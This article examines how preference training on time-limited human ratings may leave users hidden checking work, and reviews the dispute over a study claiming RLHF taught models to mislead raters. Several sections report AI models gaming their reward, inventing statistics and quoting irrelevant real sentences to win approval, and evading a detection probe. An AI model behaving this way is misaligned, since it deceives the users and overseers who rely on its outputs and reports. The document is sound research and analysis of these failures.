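# Hidden verification labor in AI outputs that human raters judge as helpful

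## What hidden verification labor is and how training on ratings could produce it

Hidden verification labor is the checking, integrating and error-finding that an AI output leaves to its user and that the output's rating does not reflect. A rater judges outputs so that a developer can train or evaluate a model, but usually doesn't have to use them. A user relies on the output and has to deal with its errors. Because developers train models partly on raters' judgments, training could fail to penalize models for work that raters don't see, and models could come to leave users more of it. Researchers dispute some of the evidence on whether this happens.

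Checking means establishing whether an output is right. Someone asks a chatbot which documents a passport renewal needs, then compares the list with the government's own page, which takes ten minutes whether or not the list is right. Integration means fitting a sound output into the user's existing plans or work. A chatbot plans a weekend trip with real trains and open museums, but the traveler still has to rearrange it around a Saturday dinner reservation. Error-finding means locating the fault once something is evidently wrong. A model writes a household budget spreadsheet that doesn't match the bank balance, and its owner spends half an hour discovering that one formula counts the rent twice.

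People who use AI at work describe much the same activities. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of tasks. The workers reported that their effort shifted from doing the task to verifying information, integrating responses and overseeing the work. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 members of the US public in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, typically against a search engine or another website. One respondent complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI." Another 24% said they check rarely or never, and 11% mentioned checking when a result looks suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out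 that this habit misses errors that look fine.

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) uses its title as a broader term for all the extra work that falls on users when a system doesn't fit their circumstances, for example because their connection is slow or it misreads their dialect. In the paper's survey of AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, 91.5% of those who met unreliable or locally irrelevant answers said they verify outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. Employers can also overlook this work. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials in a university course, recommends that departments count checking as part of tutors' workloads, because otherwise it becomes unpaid work for insecurely employed graduate teachers. Under the definition used here, however, verification labor is hidden only if the rating doesn't account for it.

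### How RLHF turns comparisons into a training signal

Preference training moves a model towards outputs that people, or models used in their place, rate higher. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The process starts when a rater compares two answers to a prompt and says which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce this rating to a win or loss before training, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The winner only has to beat the other answer, and both may be wrong. The win or loss also doesn't record how long a careful reader would need to check whether an answer is correct.

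According to Lambert, the intuition behind training on ratings is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That is plainly true for many prompts. It is less true when an answer is long, technical or full of sources, because judging it then takes real work, which is the hidden verification labor.

Developers cannot ask a person about every answer that a model tries out during training, so they fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, still the dominant choice in open work on reward models according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of them. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer 1, with score $r_1$, to answer 2, with score $r_2$:

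$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \quad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter, builds this up from a simple picture. Each answer has some positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the scores take any value, and then only the difference between them matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. To train the reward model, developers take each pair in the data, with winner $w$ and loser $l$, and minimize the average of

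$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

This penalty is about 0.13 when the winner's score leads by 2, and about 2.13 when it trails by 2.

Suppose raters comparing two styles of answer choose one 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores then differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, whatever the raters' reasons. Random mistakes shrink this gap without reversing it, but a blind spot that most raters share biases the scores.

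In the last stage, the model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a proxy for what developers want, and optimizing hard for it can make the two diverge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied this with simulated raters. A fixed "gold-standard" reward model supplied the labels, and a second reward model learned from them. The experiments optimized against the second model while tracking scores from the first. Too much optimization against the second model can lower the first model's scores. In a typical run of this kind, according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the true objective improves early in training and then gets worse.

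### Where the rewards come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that are casually called "the reward" to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The true reward is what developers want, such as a correct program. Measuring it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The human reward is the raters' judgment. The training reward is the score that the model is trained to increase. Reward hacking means raising the training reward without raising the true reward.

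Training on ratings can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may imitate the raters badly, in which case more data or a better reward model will help. Or the raters may misjudge the answers, in which case a reward model that imitates them better will copy their mistakes more faithfully. Hidden verification labor comes from the second problem, where the reward based on human judgment differs from the true reward.

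Published figures for rating time range from seconds to minutes. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a project on simulating individual raters, gives a median of 47 seconds of active time per helpfulness judgment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), ranking two long answers to a deliberately difficult query took 419 seconds. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* needed between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, using search engines and other AI models. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. In an older commercial example, people rating Google's early chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. It is harder to establish what the leading companies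 do today. Lambert calls collecting human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and even the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

Short rating times do not prove that raters miss errors. A rater can see within a minute that a poem ignored its instructions, and can check many facts in five minutes with a search engine. But raters can miss errors when a proper check would take longer than the rating. The user may then find the error only after sending figures to a client or running a program on real data. Feedback buttons inside a product only partly solve this, because a user can press one before acting on the answer.

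Developers, too, can learn of a gap only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o validate nearly anything users told it, then withdrew the update three days later. Lambert notes that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. The fault was flattery rather than a burden of checking, so the episode is evidence about proxies in general but provides little evidence about verification labor.

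### What an answer costs its user

Even a perfect judgment of correctness would miss part of the work an output leaves to its user. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who ask the same model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft, skips the check and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst saves twenty-eight minutes more, but passes the two wrong figures on to someone else.

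A simple formula puts the checking and the errors on one scale. The expected verification cost of an output, in minutes, is

$$C = t + p(1-m)h + pmL$$

Here $t$ is the checking time, $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, and $h$ is the time to redo the work. The false positive rate $m$ is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts as right, and $L$ is the loss from an error the checker misses. The user spends $t$ on every output. With probability $p(1-m)$ the output is wrong and the user notices, which adds $h$. With probability $pm$ the output is wrong and the user accepts it, which adds $L$. The formula assumes that users never reject a right answer and that redone work is correct. It has no separate term for integration, so time spent fitting an output into other work counts toward $t$.

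Lijo's model has nearly this structure. It includes the time spent checking, a repair if the check finds the error, and a larger downstream loss if it doesn't. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar model, but the redone work can also fail, and the worker's losses are separate from the employer's. A worker may then do best by skipping a check that the employer would have wanted.

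In an example with invented numbers, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, a model gets it wrong one time in ten, and a missed error takes 300 minutes to fix. Answer A links each figure to its source line in the document, so checking it takes 5 minutes and misses one error in ten. Answer B presents its figures in flowing prose with general references at the end. Checking it takes 40 minutes and misses three errors in ten.

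| Minutes | Checking, $t$ | Redoing, $p(1-m)h$ | Missed errors, $pmL$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5.4 | 3 | 13.4 |
| Answer B | 40 | 4.2 | 9 | 53.2 |
| Unaided work | – | – | – | 60 |

Both answers beat doing the task unaided, though B only just does, and B costs its user about four times as much as A.

A rater with three minutes cannot finish either check. Knowing the model's error rate would not help, since A and B are equally likely to be wrong. The rater has to judge by what is visible in three minutes, and may well prefer B for its fuller explanation and smoother prose. The rater spends three minutes whichever answer wins, but the user bears the difference of 39.8 minutes. If most raters choose B, the reward model scores its style higher and optimization makes that style more common. But raters might instead take A's visible sources as a sign of care and prefer A,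 and the formula cannot predict which answer they will choose.

Users can also skip the check. Then $t$ is 0 and $m$ is 1, and the expected time lost is $pL$, or 30 minutes for either answer. Skipping is worse than checking for A, where checking reduces the loss to 13.4 minutes, but better for B. Checking B is never the best option at any value of $L$, because accepting it unread loses less time when $L$ is below 600 minutes, and doing the task by hand loses less when $L$ is above 600. So an answer that takes a long time to check may add nothing to recorded checking time, because users skip the check and lose time to errors later. Lijo derives a related result for a worker who believes that the model errs ten times less often than it does. With the paper's example values and a model that is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, this worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task compared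 with a well-informed worker, but loses 33.5 minutes once the time lost to errors is included.

Developers could in principle put $C$, or some part of it, into the reward, and some recent training methods try to.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Does the labor exist? Do raters miss it? Does preference training increase it?

Researchers can show that hidden verification labor exists by timing users at work or counting the errors that remain in finished products. To show that raters miss this labor, they have to compare the ratings of particular outputs with the effort needed to check those same outputs, or with judgments that experts made without a time limit. To show that preference training increases the labor, they have to compare models on the same tasks, either one model before and after training or two copies trained on different rewards.

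The existence of hidden verification labor does not show that training on ratings increases it. A model without any preference training also makes mistakes, and its rambling answers may take longer to check. Training could have lowered both $t$ and $m$ and still left users with plenty to check. Total checking time can also grow because people hand more tasks to AI, even while each answer takes less work to verify. Some preference data also involves no rater's judgment. Lambert describes how developers can automatically sort answers into preferred and rejected ones for mathematics or for instructions with testable constraints, so a rater's blind spot cannot affect those labels.

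Evidence that raters overlook verification labor would not show whether training on their ratings increases or decreases it. Training strengthens the features raters reward, and the user's labor increases only if those features tend to occur in answers that are harder to check or more often wrong. Raters who like the flowing prose of answer B would increase the labor, while those who like a clear layout may reduce it without thinking about it, if a clear layout makes errors easier to find.

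## What raters overlook: confident wording, tidy structure and unsupported citations

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether raters notice fewer errors when an answer sounds confident. The researchers gave five language models requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some requests also told the model to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of crowdworkers marked factual and other errors without seeing these instructions, and a separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

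This is the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported them more often in cautious answers. The crowdworkers counted more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

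The crowdworkers' instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour. If that rate held for this task, they spent under three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in each pair.

The researchers' labels are also an imperfect standard, since the researchers knew what they were testing and describe the labels as not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Models told to be cautious also refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without any instruction.

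Raters also gave higher quality scores to answers they rated as more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), though this doesn't establish which caused the other. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing to answer lowered the quality score more than any other kind of error, and that factual errors lowered it much less. Raters can spot a refusal at a glance but have to work to find a factual error. Raters who had looked for specific errors first gave quality scores that tracked those errors more closely, so part of the problem may be what developers ask raters to do.

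In the same paper, Llama 2, which its developer had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence about the effect of RLHF. It is weak evidence because the models differed in much more than their training on ratings.

More recent studies find that even experts miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI-generated ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors (29% when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Experts who noticed an error often left their own scores unchanged. They revised their scores in 21% of cases after a wrong AI rating and 17% after a correct one. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025),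 researchers rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labeled consistent with their source texts. With help from a model that suggested possible errors, they found inconsistencies in 128. Neither study looked at ratings that a developer had collected for training, but both suggest that careless crowdworkers are not the only raters who miss errors.

### Biases that the reward model adds

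A reward model can favor an answer for reasons its raters did not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of people and reward models on the same pairs of answers. The study covered five features: length, structure (mostly list formatting), jargon, flattery and vagueness.

Ordinary pairs of answers can't isolate the effect of length, because a longer answer may also be better. The researchers therefore needed counterfactual pairs, which differ mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as tone, the model then rewrote the long version to make it short again. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so that both had the side effects of rewriting and length was the main difference between them.

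Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Between 85 and 98 pairs per feature had a clear majority. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, scored the same answers. For three of the features, the version with more of the feature won this often:

| Feature added | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% |
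| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, the highest rate of the three, but people chose it just as often, so this figure is no evidence that the models added any bias of their own. For length, people usually rejected the padded answer, while the reward models usually scored it higher. The reward models had no overall preference for jargon, but they penalized it much less often than people did.

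Reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. They chose flattering responses slightly less often than people did, but general-purpose chatbots used as judges chose them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly having more of a feature correlated with an answer winning. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a trained reward model and –0.12 for people. On average, then, the reward model favored answers with more of these features, while the people it was supposed to imitate slightly disfavored them. The correlations varied widely between features, as the results for structure show.

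The extra bias may come from how preference data records choices. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. They may have chosen many of these answers for their content, but a reward model trained only on which answer won can learn to favor lists or technical terms instead.

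Optimization can then amplify a small preference. Suppose a reward model has learned to give jargon a tiny bonus, in line with the 54.4%. When two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon always scores higher, so training always pushes the model toward jargon.

Part of the bias in training therefore does not come from the raters, and better data can reduce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. When they did this for length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%. Scores on a general test of reward models dropped by only about 0.9%.

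These results may overstate how well raters notice such features in practice. A feature is easier to notice when it is the only difference between two answers, and someone comparing two ordinary answers might not spot the padding. The study also didn't measure checking time. Jargon and vagueness probably increase it, since readers have to look up the terms, and a vague claim gives them little to compare with a source.

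### Citations and perceived usefulness

Citations are supposed to make checking easier. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) examined how well citations did this in four early AI search products, using 1,450 queries for each. They measured citation recall, the share of an answer's factual statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

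Suppose an answer makes four factual statements. Three have one citation each, and two of those citations support their statements. Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and precision is 2 out of 3, or 67%. When recall is low, the user has to find sources for the unsupported statements, and low precision means the user opens pages that turn out not to help.

Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Annotators also rated how helpful and informative each answer was on a five-point scale. They gave this rating before judging the citations, and the whole task took about four minutes for an answer with citations.

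| Product | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of –0.96, so the products with less accurate citations seemed more useful. Liu and colleagues give no correlation for recall. It is about –0.5 when calculated from the averages in the table, but the negative correlation depends entirely on YouChat, which cited almost nothing adequately and still got the highest usefulness rating. Among the other three, products with higher recall were rated more useful.

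Four products are far too few to establish a general rule, and the ratings differed by less than 0.3 points. The annotators may also have been right to mark some answers down for usefulness. Bing Chat copied more closely from its sources than the others did, which made its citations accurate but sometimes made its answers irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

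In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) compared seven systems, ranging from ones that list excerpts from sources to ones that freely rewrite and combine them. As answers moved away from the original wording, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. Besides checking that a paraphrase isn't out of context, which is all an exact quotation requires, the reader has to work out whether the new wording still means the same thing.

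This comes close to showing hidden verification labor, since the answers that people rated as more useful also took longer to check. But users have to combine a list of excerpts themselves, and a rewritten answer saves them that work. People may have rated the rewritten answers higher because they saved more work than the extra checking added, but the study didn't compare the two.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected a larger and more recent dataset of more than 12,000 votes on a public website. Visitors asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI search systems and voted for one. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each citation supported its claim. Supporting and irrelevant citations were almost equally associated with winning, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27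 in a Bradley-Terry analysis. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

The voters had asked the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted, but they could vote before relying on the answer. If they had checked the citations, supporting ones should have helped an answer much more than irrelevant ones. But the result is only a correlation, and an answer that covers more topics may have more citations of both kinds and win because of its coverage.

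### How often citations support their claims

Recent systems still often cite pages that don't support their claims. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found citation accuracy of 40–80% across AI search tools and "deep research" products, which run many searches and write a long report. Some products also listed sources they never cited in the text, which can make an answer look better supported than it is.

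In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time. When the researchers let the models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

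The test was strict because an AI judge counted uncertain cases as failures, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much higher figures, 78–94%, from a benchmark that supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. The systems were different, but the scoring method probably also explains part of the gap. These estimates are too far apart to show whether citations have improved since 2023.

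*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed conversations donated by 613 people and ran further tests on models released between February and May 2026. Of all claims, 30–46% had support in the citation directly after them. Some of the rest had support in other citations in the answer, or in pages the system had found but not cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any retrieved page, and these claims also scored lower for factual accuracy.

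Only 1–2% of the links in that study were invented. Wen and colleagues found fabricated evidence in the answers of a model trained with RLHF, but the more common problem in current search products is a real page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim. A rater can spot a dead link in a second, but has to read the page to find out that a working link doesn't support the claim.

### When a citation saves work

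A citation reduces the checking time $t$ if it takes the reader straight to a passage that confirms or refutes the claim. If it leads to a forty-page report, the reader still has to find the passage. If the passage isn't there, the reader has searched the report and still doesn't know whether the claim is true.

Experiments show that presenting evidence well can reduce the work of checking claims. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims by reading evidence one sentence at a time. When a model put the most useful sentences first, they judged 94% of claims correctly, compared with 74% when it only selected a set of sentences. They also read an average of 2.48 sentences instead of 3.85. In *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension showed people the evidence on the web page itself. Accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, and average checking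 time fell from 73 to 67 seconds. Nearly all of the time saved was on correct answers.

But a citation can also lower $t$ by persuading people not to check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations got links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, although valid ones increased it more. People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and just hovering over the number to see the web address counted as checking.

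Highlighting can have a similar effect. In *HoT* (2025), a model marked the facts in the question that its reasoning relied on. The highlights made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. In the cost formula, highlights can lower $t$ while raising the false positive rate $m$.

A rater who sees a row of citations may therefore think that an answer is easy to check, when nobody has tried.

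### When length and structure help

Preferring a longer or more structured answer can be reasonable. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, which were meant to have the same content, people chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. The simplest explanation is that they found it easier to read. A numbered list of steps or figures is probably also easier to check, because the reader can take one item at a time. But the study used one-sentence questions, and a list can be worse than prose for an argument in which each point depends on the last.

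Raters reward length only up to a point. People chose the padded answer in only about a third of the counterfactual pairs. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. In the *Search Arena* votes, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions, where a short answer is often enough. A longer answer may include a step or a warning that saves the user another search, but every extra claim is one more thing to check.

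Developers who try to remove these preferences can overcorrect. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to give less weight to structure, the models' disagreement with people on that feature rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

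## The experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead raters, and the dispute over it

If raters miss errors, a model could earn higher ratings by making its errors harder to notice. Wen and colleagues asked paid raters to judge answers from models before and after RLHF, and reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found faults in the training code that undermine much of this result (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2025).

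Wen and colleagues call it unintended sophistry when training makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong outputs are right, although the developers didn't aim for that. They contrast it with intended sophistry, which researchers induce on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or training it to write subtly flawed code. Part of the dispute is about which of the two the experiment produced.

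### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Wen and colleagues kept two answer options per question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already established the right answers.

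The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the unit tests APPS includes for that problem, 34 on average. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares its output with the expected output.

Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 for reading on 531 examples of answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder for programming on 2,148 reference programs. They then trained the models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using two rewards for reading and one for programming.

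The general reading reward came from a reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt and choose between two models' answers. The task-specific reading reward came from a reward model fitted to people's judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.

For programming, there were too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so the researchers based the training reward on how raters check programs. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest APPS tests for their problem, meaning the tests that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63), while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49.

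Only the general reading reward used the kind of chat preference data that developers commonly train on, and the programming reward used no ratings.

### How the researchers tested the raters

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the reading answers and 20 to judge the programs. They used a practice round to remove those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or submitted what looked like a chatbot's verdict. This left 35 raters for the reading answers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and 10 for the programs, all students of computer science or electronic engineering.

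Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Reading all of it at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes, so they had to search or skim. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. The researchers paid readers $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and paid programmers up to $9 for a right verdict given with full confidence. The raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same problem twice.

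They also had an easier job than many raters who supply training data, because they only had to decide whether an output was correct, without weighing its tone, length or general helpfulness.

### More approval without more correctness

The results cover 250 problems per task. Approval is the share of outputs that raters considered correct:

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
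|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different problems.

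With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. Their error rate rose by 15.6 percentage points, while their approval rate rose by only 6.0. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, accepting more wrong answers can't explain the whole increase in errors, so raters must also have rejected more correct ones.

Error rates rose for most raters in all three settings (76% with the general reading reward, 71% with the task-specific one and 90% in programming). The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049) because it comes from only ten people.

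The raters did not put in less effort either. Readers used the full three minutes for both the starting model and the trained model. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the starting model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's programs.

Checking time therefore rose by only 18 seconds, but under the earlier formula the increase in missed errors adds much more time. With the invented values of 60 minutes to redo a task and 300 to deal with a missed error, a wrong program takes 240 minutes more when the user misses the error than when the user catches it. A rise of 18.3 points in the false positive rate then adds about 44 minutes to the expected time spent on a wrong program.

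### How the wrong outputs changed

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Raters often found the starting model's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical, and sometimes it began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently. On a question about open-access journals, it backed the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the rater gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. It also quoted real sentences that didn't support its answer, which are harder to catch because a rater who looks for them in the passage will find them.

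In programming, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one part of the job) and more complicated branching. Raters found the logic harder to follow, so they relied on their own tests. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test, but the trained model's could pass all three to five. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program passed every test its rater tried, even though it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

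Raters also looked for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of them, which is an improvement in itself, but it removed a sign that had helped raters spot bad programs.

An automatic detector did no better. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a classifier that uses a model's internal activations, and it identified deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own trained model, it did little better than guessing.

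### Training on true correctness

The same training could also have made outputs more convincing for reasons unrelated to the rewards. As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. A reading answer earned the reward only if it chose the right option, and a program only if it passed every APPS test. Raters then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 problems.

Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment. In programming, raters became more confident and better calibrated. In reading, they often said they were unsure, because the reward covered only the chosen option and the arguments had not become more persuasive.

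The control suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible, but it can't show whether the flaws came from the raters or from how the researchers built the rewards.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment. When they reran the original code for the general reading reward, the automatic measurements showed the same pattern: training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time. This led them to inspect the code, where they found two faults in the reading task.

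The first was that the model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, because the code limited its input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened and full stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as having too little information to determine the answer.

The second was that the reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. It therefore couldn't distinguish a genuine quotation from an invented one, or reward a right answer for agreeing with the text.

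Together these faults left the model little to learn except persuasion. The model usually couldn't work out the answer, and the reward model couldn't have confirmed a right one but could still give a more plausible argument a higher score. An appendix to the original paper lists the training inputs without the passage, but a reader could easily take that listing for shorthand, and the main text doesn't mention the omission.

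The faults in the programming part were smaller. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were too long, so their endings were cut off. The model's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have pushed it toward dense code.

### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then trained a model on the general reading reward with three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which could take in at most 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer, whereas the original had to choose first and then justify its choice. The new prompts also described a checker that marks which quotations match the story word for word.

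Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

With three changes at once, it isn't clear which of them made the difference. So Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that takes out one change and keeps the rest. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. There are four possible combinations, of which they ran three:

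| | Shortened story, none for the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Old model and prompts | Accuracy falls slightly | Not run |
| New model and prompts | Accuracy stays near chance | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row shows that access to the story made a large difference to accuracy. The left column is harder to interpret because the result depends on how reward hacking is defined. Chandna and colleagues say that it had already disappeared in the ablation, but they define it as the training reward rising while the true reward falls. Under the broader definition given earlier, a model is still reward hacking if its score rises while its accuracy stays near chance. The original claim by Wen and colleagues was also that approval rose while correctness stayed nearly flat.

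The ablation is also hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that the reward hacking was due entirely to the missing text, because reward hacking as they define it didn't return when they removed the text again. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed, and the critics acknowledge they didn't test these separately. The new prompts could matter a lot if the reward model could distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones, because the original model misled people partly by inventing quotations.

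Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the group had a small academic budget. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would find the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reading reward or the programming training.

### The reply

A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a response from the original researchers. They describe their work as a model organism, a system built to display a problem for study, and say the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They still consider the deception unintended, and add that intention is a matter of degree.

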